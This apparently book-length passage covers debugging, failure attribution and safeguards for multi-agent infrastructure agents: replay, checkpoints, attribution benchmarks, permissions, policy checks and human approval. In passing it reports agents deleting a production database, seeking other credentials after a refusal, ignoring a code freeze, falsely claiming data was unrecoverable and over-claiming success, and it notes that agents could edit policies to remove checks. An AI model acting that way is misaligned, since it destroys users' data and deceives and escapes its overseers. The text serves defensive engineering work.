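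Different wording is often harmless, as with the two answers about Feynman's birthplace, which are both correct. But an agent rereads its own text at every step, so a small difference can lead to a different command later. One rerun is therefore weak evidence. Suppose a fault makes 10% of runs fail and an engineer tries a repair that does nothing. If the runs are independent, three reruns will all succeed 73% of the time. The engineer would have to require 29 successes in a row to bring the chance of accepting the useless repair below 5%.

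**The cluster has changed too.** Even if the model behaved identically, `kubectl get pods` would now list the repaired pods, and the surge in traffic would be over. Some failures depend on timing. In the canary case, agent B copied the bad image 2.1 seconds before agent A repaired the original, so a rerun with slightly different delays could have avoided the failure.

**Repeating a command can do new damage.** Repeating a command to rent two more machines rents another two. Idempotent commands, such as setting a deployment to six copies, avoid this problem because running them twice has the same effect as running them once. But repeating an idempotent command can still undo a later repair. If version 2.4 caused the outage and engineers have gone back to 2.3, repeating the command that deployed 2.4 brings the outage back.

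### Recorded results and checkpoints

A safer way to repeat a run is to replay it from recordings. The harness saves every tool result during the original run. In the replay, it answers each tool call from the recording and sends nothing to the cluster. Engineers can show the model the same evidence many times, perhaps with a different prompt. This works until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording, such as reading a log it ignored the first time. The engineers then have to supply a result themselves, run the command on a copy of the cluster, or stop the replay.

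A recording may also lack the most important result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a command that takes effect just before the program that sent it crashes, so the result is never saved. The trace then looks as if the command had never arrived. The operator has to check the cluster or its audit log before trying again. Jarmak's remedy is to save an ID for the operation before sending the command. A replacement agent can then retry with the same ID, and a receiving system that supports such IDs can return the earlier result without repeating the action.

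A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agents' state from which they can continue. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, built a debugging tool that uses checkpoints. They first interviewed five Microsoft developers who had worked with multi-agent systems. The developers read logs of 50 to more than 100 messages in a single text file and had to restart the whole run to test any change.

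The tool AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message. A user can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there, to test whether a clearer instruction would have prevented a mistake. The tool keeps the original conversation for comparison.

Epperson and colleagues tested AGDebugger on two runs, of 71 and 90 messages, in which a team of five agents had answered a web research question wrongly. Six participants looked for the errors, using the full tool on one run and a version without resets on the other. They read for about ten minutes on average before their first edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions.

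Eight other participants received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Only two succeeded, and both edited messages near the start. Some of the others couldn't tell whether their edits had any effect, partly because the model's output varied and the agents still had the earlier conversation in their context. The participants still rated the reset function 4.9 out of 5.

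The study shows that developers like being able to go back and edit, but not that this helps them find errors. It was also small, and all the participants came from the company that built the tool.

AGDebugger restores the agents only approximately. It saves the web-browsing agent's page address and scroll position, but not the state of the website. Epperson and colleagues consider this good enough because the agent looks at the page again before it continues. They also acknowledge that the tool can't undo an action such as sending an email.

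These limits matter more on a live cluster. If an engineer resets an agent to its state at 14:02 and resumes it at 15:30, the agent's next call returns the cluster's state at 15:30, including the damage from the original run. To repeat the failure, the engineer would also need a copy of the cluster as it was at 14:02.

### State that disappears with the container

A checkpoint is useful only if it survives the failure. Agents often run in containers, which are isolated running copies of a software image. Platforms such as Kubernetes stop and replace containers during normal operation, and anything an agent has saved only inside its container is then lost.

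*Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, October 2026) examined this problem in 433 open-source agent systems that used LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and included files for running them in containers. Of these systems, 265 had to keep conversations, paused runs or memories between requests.

| What should survive | Systems assessed | Systems that fail |
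|---|---|---|
| Saved state, when the container restarts | 265 | 99 (37.4%) |
| Saved state, when the platform replaces the container | 265 | 110 (41.5%) |
| A run that is waiting for a person, when the container restarts | 56 | 23 (41.1%) |

Of the 99 systems that lose their state on a restart, 77 had no permanent storage. The other 22 had some but did not save the agent's state to it. The problem in the last row of the table affects any team that relies on human approval, because an operator may return to approve a repair and find that the request no longer exists.

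The researchers based these figures on the systems' code and settings, then tested 12 of the systems by restarting, replacing or killing their containers. Of the 16 failures they had predicted, 14 occurred. The other two did not, because the software that ran had safeguards that weren't in the public code. One tested system, SRE-Agent, kept its conversations through a restart but lost them when its container was replaced.

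Saving a run's state doesn't guarantee that the run can resume after an interruption. Of 61 systems that ran agents in the background, 54 had no way to resume an interrupted run. When LangGraph resumes a run, it may repeat the interrupted step. In tests of two systems that used its production server, the server resumed the runs after 10 to 221 seconds and repeated the interrupted model call. If an interrupted step had already rented a machine, repeating it could rent another.

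Shutdowns often cause such interruptions. LangGraph's server allows 180 seconds for running work to finish, but Docker, a common program for running containers, kills the server after ten seconds by default. All eight deployments that Mastouri and colleagues could assess kept the ten-second limit.

The percentages describe public LangGraph projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, and may not apply to commercial products. They count systems that would lose data, whether or not any has done so yet. The risk is a particular problem for operations agents, because if an agent runs on the cluster it is repairing, the same outage can take down the service and erase the record of what the agent did. Keeping checkpoints outside the container and sending traces to a separate system as the agent works would preserve that record.

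### The agent's own explanation

An agent's explanation of what went wrong is newly generated text, as were the confession at PocketOS and the false claim by Replit's agent that it could not restore the database. The model has no separate memory of how it chose a command, and if the harness has condensed the conversation, the model may fill the gaps with guesses. A leading question such as "Why did you ignore the warning?" may produce an apology for ignoring a warning that never reached the agent. People may still ask the agent because it is quick, or because it seems the only option when other records are missing.

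Reasoning the agent wrote before running the command is better evidence, because the later damage can't have influenced it. It still may not match what the agent did, as in the failed runs where Kimi K2 identified the right next command and then ran a different one.

Claims of success need the same caution. Jarmak reports that in a comparison of four models over 1,750 runs, one model submitted its work every time, but only 44% of its submissions passed an outside check. Like Sebin and colleagues, Jarmak requires independent evidence before counting work as complete.

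An operator can break the agent's explanation into separate statements and check each one. For the missing checkout settings, the checks might look like this:

| The agent's statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "I confirmed that nothing was using the settings." | Look in the trace for a call that read this information before the deletion |
| "Another agent told me they were unused." | Find the message and compare the wording |
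| "I deleted only old settings." | Compare the statement with the deletions under the agent's account in the audit log |
| "I trusted the label." | No record can confirm this directly |

The last statement is about a motive, but engineers can still test whether the label made a difference. They can return to a checkpoint before the deletion and, without giving the agent access to the cluster, run it several times with the original label in the recorded result and several times with the corrected one. If the agent usually requests the deletion when the label is wrong and rarely when it is correct, the label probably contributed to the mistake.

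## Deciding which agent and which step caused the failure

An operator with a complete trace still has to decide which agent caused a failed run and at which step. Researchers call this task failure attribution. The answer depends partly on what "caused" means, and two common definitions can lead an operator to blame different agents for the same failure.

### The earliest fix and the point of no return

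In both definitions, a run is a numbered series of steps. One agent acts at each step, and the run as a whole either succeeds or fails.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, and replace the action at *t* with a correct one. If the run would then have succeeded, *t* is a decisive step. A run can have several decisive steps, so the definition selects the first:

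earliest fix = the smallest *t* at which a correction turns failure into success

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the moment when the run can no longer succeed:

point of no return = the smallest *t* after which every possible continuation fails

In both cases, the responsible agent is the one that acted at the selected step. Suppose that three steps lead to the loss of a database:

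1. A planner has to remove an old test volume, but it writes the name of the production volume in its plan.
2. A reviewer, whose job is to check such names against an inventory, approves the plan.
3. A script deletes the volume immediately, without further checks.

Correcting either the plan at step 1 or the review at step 2 would have saved the database. The earliest fix is therefore at step 1, which makes the planner responsible. The point of no return is at step 2, because the reviewer could still have rejected the plan, but nothing could stop the script after the approval. By that criterion, the reviewer is responsible. Chen and colleagues intend this result, because they attribute a failure to the verifier if it should have caught another agent's error.

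Attributing the failure to the planner is more useful for repair. The planner introduced the wrong volume name at step 1, so engineers can restart the run from just before that step and look for the cause, perhaps an outdated list or two volumes with similar names. If they improve only the reviewer, the planner will keep producing wrong names that the reviewer has to catch.

Naming the reviewer is more useful for accountability, because the team relied on it to stop this kind of mistake and had no later safeguard. But naming only the reviewer is incomplete, because people decided that one agent's approval was enough to delete a production volume, and they have to answer to customers.

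Which step makes the loss inevitable also depends on the platform. If the platform delays deletions by 48 hours, as Railway now does, the loss can still be prevented after the approval. Responsibility then moves to whoever should have cancelled the deletion, even though the planner and the reviewer made the same mistakes.

The condition that every possible continuation fails is strict for language models, because they may detect a mistake at any time before the damage happens. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that stronger agents may repair early errors themselves. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), only 11.1% of failures in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, have a decisive step that a replay can verify.

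A less strict approach is to estimate the chance of success after each step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) proposes measuring how promising a run still is by continuing it from different points. In the example, suppose that the planner writes a wrong name 5% of the time and the reviewer never rejects a right one. The chance of success then depends on how many wrong names the reviewer catches:

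| Reviewer | Before the plan | After the wrong name | After the approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 99% | 80% | 0% |
| Catches 20% | 96% | 20% | 0% |

The run's chance of success drops most at the review if the reviewer is good, but at the plan if the reviewer is poor, because the run is then already likely to fail before the review. The largest drop is a sensible guide to where runs go wrong, but it would be an odd basis for accountability, because a reviewer that usually misses errors would get less of the blame than a careful one that missed a single error.

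### Who&When

Zhang and colleagues built a test set, Who&When, from their definition, and many later studies use it. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm built 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and each supplied one failure. The other 58 failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The agents had to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and combining what they found.

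Three experts labelled the runs, naming one agent and one step for each and explaining the mistake. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run. To tell whether an agent had missed something on a website, for example, they had to visit the site themselves. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until everyone agreed.

The labels in Who&When are the experts' careful judgments about what a correction would have changed, and the experts did not rerun the agents to check. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts chose the most serious mistake, which may not be the earliest one that fits the definition. A method's accuracy on Who&When is therefore how often it agrees with these experts.

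Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error. In the first, they gave the model the whole log at once. In the second, they gave it one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labeled as wrong. In the third, a binary search, they had the model pick which half of the log contained the error, then repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Tokens used on Magentic-One logs |
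|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% | none |
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% | 34,659 |

The accuracies are simple averages over the two groups of systems, with and without the correct answer to the original question. Reading the whole log was the most accurate method for finding the agent, but it was the least accurate for finding the step and did worse than guessing. Even step-by-step reading was only 2.6 percentage points better than guessing at finding the step. On the longest Magentic-One runs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

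A combined method first used the whole log to identify the responsible agent, then checked only that agent's steps. On the Magentic-One runs, it raised accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 149,177 tokens.

Agent accuracy can be far higher than step accuracy because one agent acts many times in a run, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. If the responsible agent took 20 of the 50 steps in a run, a step picked at random has a 40% chance of belonging to that agent but only a 2% chance of being the step that caused the failure. In the Magentic-One runs, the agent that browsed the web was responsible most often, so a method could also get fairly high agent accuracy by naming it every time.

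All three methods correctly identified this agent when Zhang and colleagues added up the results over many runs. Such totals can help a team decide which agent to improve first, but they help less after an outage, when an operator has to find the particular action that caused it.

### What fuller traces add

Some of these errors were hard to find because the logs lacked the evidence. Who&When records what the agents wrote, but not the full instructions and messages they received, so a developer may not be able to tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of the Who&When runs.

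Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three systems. One system, SWE-Agent, is a single programming agent, but they treat its planning and tool use as separate components. Each run's trace includes the agents' inputs, tool logs and settings, and comes with the software needed to rerun the agents.

The best method without reruns was an agent that could look up the input and output of any step. With the full trace and the correct answer to the task, it identified the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. When the researchers removed the inputs and settings, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. The researchers report the 13-point difference in step accuracy as a 76% relative improvement.

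Early mistakes were much harder to find than late ones. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. Most of that system's decisive mistakes came early, often in the initial plan, and became visible only when later work failed. People also find it hard to agree on which step caused a failure. Before the three annotators discussed their labels, their agreement was 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for agents, where 1 is complete agreement.

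### ASCon and error-propagation modelling

By late 2026 the best methods did considerably better than the first three. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on labelled failures. The model represents each step as a list of numbers, which it adjusts using the steps before and after it. It handles earlier and later steps separately, because earlier ones help to show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show its effects. It then builds a profile of each agent from that agent's steps, uses the profile to reassess those steps, and gives every agent and every step a probability of being at fault.

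ASCon identified the right agent in 81.0% of runs and the right step in 63.3% on TracerTraj, a set of coding, mathematics and general tasks, after training on 3,208 other runs from the same set. On Who&When, without further training, it scored 45.7% for agents and 20.1% for steps. A team that wanted the higher accuracy would probably need many labelled failures from its own agents. Labelling 3,208 runs by hand would take about 1,470 hours at the pace of the experts who labelled Who&When, although deliberately inserting errors can produce labels with less work.

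Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead guide a general language model through the log:

1. The model finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer, and maps which steps used information from which earlier ones.
2. It traces this information back from the visible failure. It then works forwards and marks where an error entered, where it spread and where an agent corrected it.
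3. It looks separately for loops in which agents repeat work without making progress.
4. It selects up to four suspicious steps and judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run.

Liao and colleagues call the last step counterfactual verification, but the model only reasons about the correction and does not rerun anything.

The two methods can be compared on Who&When. The combined figures for error-propagation modelling weight its two groups of runs by size.

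| Method on the 184 Who&When runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| ASCon alone | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ASCon's results | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| Error-propagation modelling with GPT-4o | 69.0% | 44.6% |

ASCon is most useful as a source of hints for a larger model. With those hints, DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly doubled its step accuracy and came within two runs of matching error-propagation modelling. The difference is too small to show which method is better, especially because the methods used different language models.

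Accuracy depends heavily on the model. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, error-propagation modelling had a step accuracy of only about 35%. Liao and colleagues don't explain why the older GPT-4o did best, but they may have fitted their prompts to it. Their method still greatly improved on the 2025 results that used GPT-4o. Much of the progress therefore came from organising the evidence better.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, compared methods more evenly by rerunning ten earlier ones under the same set-up with 2026 models. Their own method starts from the final result, follows handoffs backwards and replaces repeated text with references. In each test, it was 1.84 to 3.26 percentage points more accurate than the best rival at finding the step that caused the failure. The saving in tokens was clearer than this gain in accuracy, at 66% to 90% compared with the same rival.

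A high score can also come from a pattern in the test set. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that, on one part of Who&When, a rule that always names the last step beats the best method in the original Who&When paper. Some later methods do clearly better than such rules.

The newer Who&When Pro doesn't rely on expert opinion. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed, so the faulty step was known. But inserting an error can leave clues to where it is. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one group of runs, no reasoning appeared after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

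### Testing an answer by rerunning

Both definitions are about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and a log records only what did happen. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should test such claims by running the alternative. An investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the agents and their environment to the state just before the suspected step.
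2. Continue the run several times without any change, as a control, since a failed run may succeed on a second attempt by luck.
3. Continue it several times with the suspected mistake corrected, and compare the results.

Testing three suspected steps takes 60 reruns if each step gets ten reruns with the step corrected and ten with it unchanged. If each rerun occupies a test cluster for 15 minutes, that is 15 hours of cluster time. Testing every step of a 50-step run this way would take 1,000 reruns.

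To reduce the work, Chen and colleagues tested at most three steps per run and watched only the next three steps after each correction. The method raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more of the 220 failures. The short window shows whether the agent's behaviour improves straight away, but not whether the whole task would have succeeded. It also can't establish that every continuation would have failed, which their definition requires.

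Reruns also have to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed series of actions so that no language model added variation. The restored copies always behaved like each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when tools failed. When the researchers saved that position too, the differences disappeared.

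An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed the problem. The differences never changed the final score, so the experiment does not show how often such a fault would lead an investigator to blame the wrong agent or step.

### From attribution to repair

A team usually wants to know the cause of a failure so that it can fix the run or the system. MARS, which Lu and Zhang (2027) present in *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tries to find the mistake and repair the run automatically. It explores several alternative continuations of the run. In each one, it can return to an earlier saved state, run the agents for four steps with a hint about the suspected mistake, or run them for four steps without a hint. A language model scores the progress using the failure types in MAST, and MARS spends more effort on the promising alternatives. It stops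 when the model judges the task complete or after 75 attempts.

Lu and Zhang tested MARS on general research questions from the GAIA test set. With GPT-5.4-mini and a central coordinating agent, MARS repaired 40 of the 106 failed runs (38%), which raised the share of solved tasks from 35.8% to 60.0%. DoVer, an earlier method that edits the coordinator's plans and messages, repaired 26. With Nemotron-3-Nano, a smaller open model from Nvidia, MARS repaired 29 of 141 failures.

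An attempted repair with GPT-5.4-mini used about 1.5 million tokens on average. Stopping after four steps to reassess helped limit token use. In a smaller test with another model, running every alternative to the end used 3.1 million tokens per failure instead of 0.9 million. It also solved only 15 of the 66 tasks instead of 20, because the agents went further in a wrong direction before MARS checked them.

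A successful repair doesn't prove that MARS found the cause, because a hint such as "check the source again" might rescue a run at many steps. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which scores a diagnosis by whether acting on it works in a replay, acknowledges that the successful change may not be at the earliest cause. That is acceptable if the aim is to finish the task, but it makes a successful repair weak evidence of which agent was responsible.

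MARS saves the agents' conversations, memories and working files, which is enough to go back and retry a research question. On live infrastructure, a team would need a copy of the cluster to run the search on, as they would with AGDebugger.

### Failures without a single cause

Many failed runs contain several mistakes. In TRAIL, another set of agent traces, 81.1% of the 143 runs have more than one labelled error, and the average run has four. How these mistakes combine affects what the definitions can identify.

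Suppose a backup agent switches off backups and a planner later names the wrong volume for deletion. Correcting either mistake would save the data. The earliest possible correction is to the backup agent's mistake, simply because that agent acted first, even if the team considers the planner's mistake more serious.

Suppose two agents independently add the production volume to a deletion list that nobody reviews. Correcting either entry alone would not save the data, so there is no earliest fix. The point of no return is the first entry, although the volume would have been deleted even if that agent had acted correctly. A more useful report would list each set of corrections that would have prevented the loss. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) moves toward this by keeping the differing answers of several experts, who may reasonably disagree about which steps caused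 a failure.

Some failures come from the order of events. In the canary case, neither agent's action was clearly wrong, but their overlapping work left the bad image in place. A method that must name one agent might return the one that copied the image, and engineers might then rewrite its prompt without preventing the next overlap. Both definitions also assume that one agent acts at a time, which is often untrue on a live cluster. An investigator should be able to answer "no single agent" and identify the conflicting actions.

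The test sets described here consist mostly of research questions, programming and mathematics, where the final answer is right or wrong. Operations failures are harder to classify, so investigators have to choose the outcome they want to explain before they look for its cause. The PocketOS run failed if failure means an interruption for customers, but not if it means permanent data loss, because Railway recovered the database. The deletion request is an obvious place to start explaining the interruption.

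Investigators of infrastructure failures may also have better evidence than the experts who labelled Who&When. A wrong research answer can emerge gradually from many plausible steps, whereas a deletion often appears in an audit log. An investigator can work back from that log entry even if no automatic method has identified the right step.

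## Limits that apply before a command runs

Identifying the agent that deleted a database doesn't restore the data, so operators also need limits that apply before a command takes effect. The easiest limit to set is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never delete production data". The model reads it as part of its context and usually follows it, but nothing enforces it, as Jason Lemkin found with his code freeze.

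Permissions limit an agent because a separate program enforces them. In a Kubernetes cluster, the API server checks each request against rules set by administrators and rejects forbidden requests with error code 403. The check considers factors such as the user, the user's groups and the action, such as "get" or "delete". It doesn't consider the agent's reasons, so a persuasive but mistaken argument for a deletion has no effect. But if the account has permission to delete, this check allows disastrous deletions as well as sensible ones.

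Operators who want an enforced limit are sometimes told to rely on instructions to the agent instead. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a Railway customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that Railway does not have one, and that the customer should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive.

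### Which account, and which environment

Suppose that staging and production each have a claim called `orders-data`, the record that links the shop's orders database to its disk. A clean-up agent has to delete the one in staging, but its settings file points to production, where engineers have stopped the database for maintenance. The agent requests:

`kubectl delete pvc orders-data -n shop`

No pod is using the claim, so Kubernetes would delete it immediately, and probably the disk too.

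A read-only role prevents an agent from deleting anything, whether the deletion is mistaken or correct, so somebody else has to carry out the repairs. The role doesn't limit what the agent can do with other credentials it finds. Read access can also expose sensitive data, since logs may contain passwords or customer data.

Some platforms divide permissions more finely. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* describes a permission for deleting databases that is separate from the one for viewing them. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a limit on permissions that applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent gets only the rights that both the user's roles and the limit allow, so a user can keep the right to delete without passing it to the agent. This depends on Snowflake recognising that an agent is acting.

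A credential that works only in staging would also stop the command, and the error would reveal the mistake in the settings file. It wouldn't stop an agent that works in production from picking the wrong claim there. Teams would also have more credentials to manage, since three agents that each work on five projects in two environments need 30. A team may be tempted to issue one broad token instead, which defeats the purpose of separate roles.

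Railway has tried to keep tokens out of files that agents can read. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's MCP server, which gives outside agents a fixed set of tools, uses short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk, and the user chooses which projects they cover. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and an old token elsewhere on the machine still works, so his conclusion that an agent can't "go rogue" is too strong.

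The harness also has to recognise a refusal. According to Railway's *Public API*, a denied request returns HTTP status 200, which normally means success, with the error code `INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR` and the message "Not Authorized". A harness that checks only the status could record a denied deletion as done, and one that checks only the code might keep retrying. The agent at PocketOS responded to a credential problem by looking for another credential, so it is safer for the harness to stop an agent after a refusal and ask a person.

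### Dry runs and plans

A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it. When a command includes `--dry-run=server`, the API server processes the request as usual, including validation and policy checks, but doesn't store the result (Kubernetes, 2019). This catches a misspelled name, a missing permission or a broken rule.

A dry run would probably not save `orders-data`. Its output shows that the server would delete the claim, which is what the agent wanted, but not that the claim belongs to production or that the disk would be deleted too. Controllers delete the disk later, and they don't act on a dry run. According to the Knative project, whose software runs web services on Kubernetes, a dry run also starts no pods and the cluster contacts no outside systems, so a rollout with a nonexistent image can pass a dry run and then stall.

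A cluster may send requests to an outside program for checking, and that program may have side effects of its own. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the server rejects a dry run if such a program doesn't support dry runs, so some commands can't be previewed.

A Terraform plan is more useful against deletions, because it lists every object that Terraform would destroy. The list matters most when nobody asked for a deletion. For example, changing certain database settings forces Terraform to destroy the database and create a new one. A short script can reject any plan that destroys a database, whether or not the agent notices the deletion.

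A change can fail even if its plan looks fine. The provider may have run out of the requested machines, or the account may have reached a quota. When Terraform replaces an object, it normally destroys the old one before creating the new one, so a failure between the two steps leaves neither in place. A plan can also become stale if someone changes the infrastructure before Terraform applies the plan. Planning also takes time, often minutes for a large system, which can delay recovery during an outage.

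### A policy check at the cluster's entrance

A policy check can reject a particular request even when the account's permissions generally allow that action. For example, an administrator could require an approval note on any production claim before anyone deletes it. The API server would then reject the agent's delete command if the claim had no note. The check adds little delay, but somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and a badly written rule can block urgent repairs.

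An administrator can easily set up a policy that does nothing, because a policy has no effect until someone also creates a binding for it, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*. The sample policy on that page covers requests to create and update objects, so an unchanged copy won't check deletions. According to Kubernetes, if the server can't work out whether a policy applies, it rejects the request when the policy's failure setting is "Fail" and skips the policy when the setting is "Ignore".

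Kubernetes exempts these policies from their own checks so that a faulty policy can't lock everyone out of the cluster. An agent that can edit policies could therefore remove the rule. An agent that can edit claims could also add the approval note itself. Operators have to prevent both with ordinary permissions.

### Deletion protection and what Railway changed

If the command passes all these checks, a delay can still save the data. A week after the PocketOS loss, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the 48-hour delay on deletions through the API.

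The lack of a delay had already hurt at least one other customer. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes used the same API call and mistakenly deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The customer doesn't mention an agent. Hesitating "before a bad command", which the changelog says people do and agents don't, doesn't help someone who is sure they have the right volume.

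A delay before deletion helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and Railway's delay doesn't cover tables deleted inside a database. Delays can also confuse users and block their work. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon was told that a volume had been deleted, saw it still listed and tried five times in all before learning that Railway had delayed the deletion. An agent could easily do the same, or look for a more drastic method. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit.

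In May, Railway (2026) let administrators restrict deployments to code from approved GitHub organisations. In August, Railway's *Changelog #0303* (2026) announced a way to cancel the deletion of a storage bucket and a review step for template edits. It also introduced access groups, a trial feature that limits which projects an enterprise customer's staff can see. Access groups should narrow what those employees' account tokens can do, because a token can do only what its owner can. They would not limit an administrator's token, because administrators still have access to every project.

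Abdelwahab also promised to make the scope of each token clearer when users create one. Railway's documentation now warns that the account token is the broadest kind, but it still lists no token that can change a project without being able to delete its volumes. The company has done more to make deletions reversible than to limit who can request them.

### Human approval

Requiring approval lets a person judge whether a deletion makes sense, which none of the automatic checks can do. It probably prevented a loss in the case danniel-porto described in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*. Railway's agent had told this user that it had erased a volume and created a new one. But Railway's automated reply pointed out that the screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", so they had been waiting for approval and never took effect.

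Approval works less well if the approver sees only what the agent believes. Most people would approve a request to "delete the unused staging claim `orders-data`". An ordinary program should therefore add facts such as the cluster's name, the disk's size and the time of the last write. The approval should cover only that exact command and expire after a few minutes, because the cluster may change.

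The number of approval requests is a bigger problem. If several agents send 300 requests a day and checking one properly takes two minutes, checking them all takes ten hours. An approver who spends five seconds on each finishes in 25 minutes but barely reads them. If one request in 300 is dangerous, the approver has also learned from hundreds of harmless ones that pressing "Approve" is safe. If only six of the 300 actions are irreversible and the agents ask about only those, checking takes 12 minutes a day. The team then has to decide in advance which actions it can reverse, and an urgent repair at night may still wait until someone wakes up.

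Each safeguard also covers only some of the ways to lose the same data:

| Safeguard | Deleting the claim through the cluster | Deleting the disk through the cloud account | Deleting the tables through a database login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only role in the cluster | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| Policy check at the API server | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| 48-hour delay on deleting disks | Leaves time to cancel | Leaves time to cancel | No effect |
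| Read-only database account | No effect | No effect | Blocks it |

### AOI: separate agents for planning, reading and changing

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built permission limits into the structure of a multi-agent system. The system, published in March 2026, has four agents:

- The Observer plans the investigation and chooses the next step, but never contacts the cluster.
- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing pods or fetching logs.
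- The Executor makes changes. Its commands must match one of 47 permitted patterns, and it can ask for one more reading before it acts.
- The Compressor shortens the raw output for the Observer.

The system runs the Probe or the Executor, one at a time, for up to 15 rounds. The Probe can explore up to five times in each round. In one test, databases could not start because someone had deleted the cluster's storage class, which their storage claims depended on. The Probe found that the storage class was missing, and the Executor recreated it, deleted the stuck claims and restarted the services. All 12 pods were running after 13 rounds and about 19 minutes.

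Deleting these claims was harmless because they had never been linked to a disk. But a command to delete a claim full of customer data looks the same, so a list of permitted patterns would allow it too. The Observer also chooses repairs based on a summary, so it can miss a warning that the Compressor left out.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI using 86 AIOpsLab tasks on live Kubernetes clusters. Only 13 required a repair, and the others involved detecting, locating or explaining a fault.

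| Model and system | All 86 tasks | 13 repair tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain agent | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, STRATUS (average of five runs) | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, AOI (average of five runs) | 38.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, plain agent | 57.0% | 76.9% |

In the headline result, AOI with Qwen3-14B solved 66.3% of tasks, compared with 41.9% for STRATUS. A task counted as solved if any of five runs succeeded. This measure is generous for live infrastructure, where a failed attempt may leave damage. Yang and colleagues also compare the 66.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 57.0%, but Claude had only one run.

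The AOI paper attributes much of AOI's advantage over STRATUS to separating reading from writing, which it argues stops agents from attempting repairs too early. This is plausible, but AOI also differs from STRATUS in its memory, its summaries and its repeated probing, and no test removes only the separation. Such a test could let the Probe make changes and leave everything else the same. The scores also count only solved tasks, so they don't measure how many harmful commands the limits stopped. The clearest conclusion is that strict limits didn't prevent AOI from outperforming STRATUS, although a stronger model without the separation did best on repairs.

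### Proximo: a small practical example

Proximo is an open-source layer between an agent and Proxmox, the virtual-machine software in the two-PC experiment. Its author, broadway, in *[Community project] Proximo*, describes a design that combines several of these safeguards. The agent uses a token with limited rights, and every change needs a preview. Before deleting storage, for example, Proximo lists the virtual machines that would lose a disk and identifies which would no longer start. It also keeps a tamper-evident log and takes a snapshot before risky changes if the storage supports snapshots.

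Requiring a preview doesn't stop an agent from requesting one and then proceeding regardless of what it shows. The author replied that a person confirms destructive operations separately. An administrator in the same discussion objected that an agent could misread the preview in an unusual situation, and that a read-only version would be little more than a monitoring script. The author replied that Proxmox itself enforces the token's limits, whatever the agent does. An optional feature that runs commands inside containers bypasses the Proxmox interface and grants almost full control, so it is off by default.

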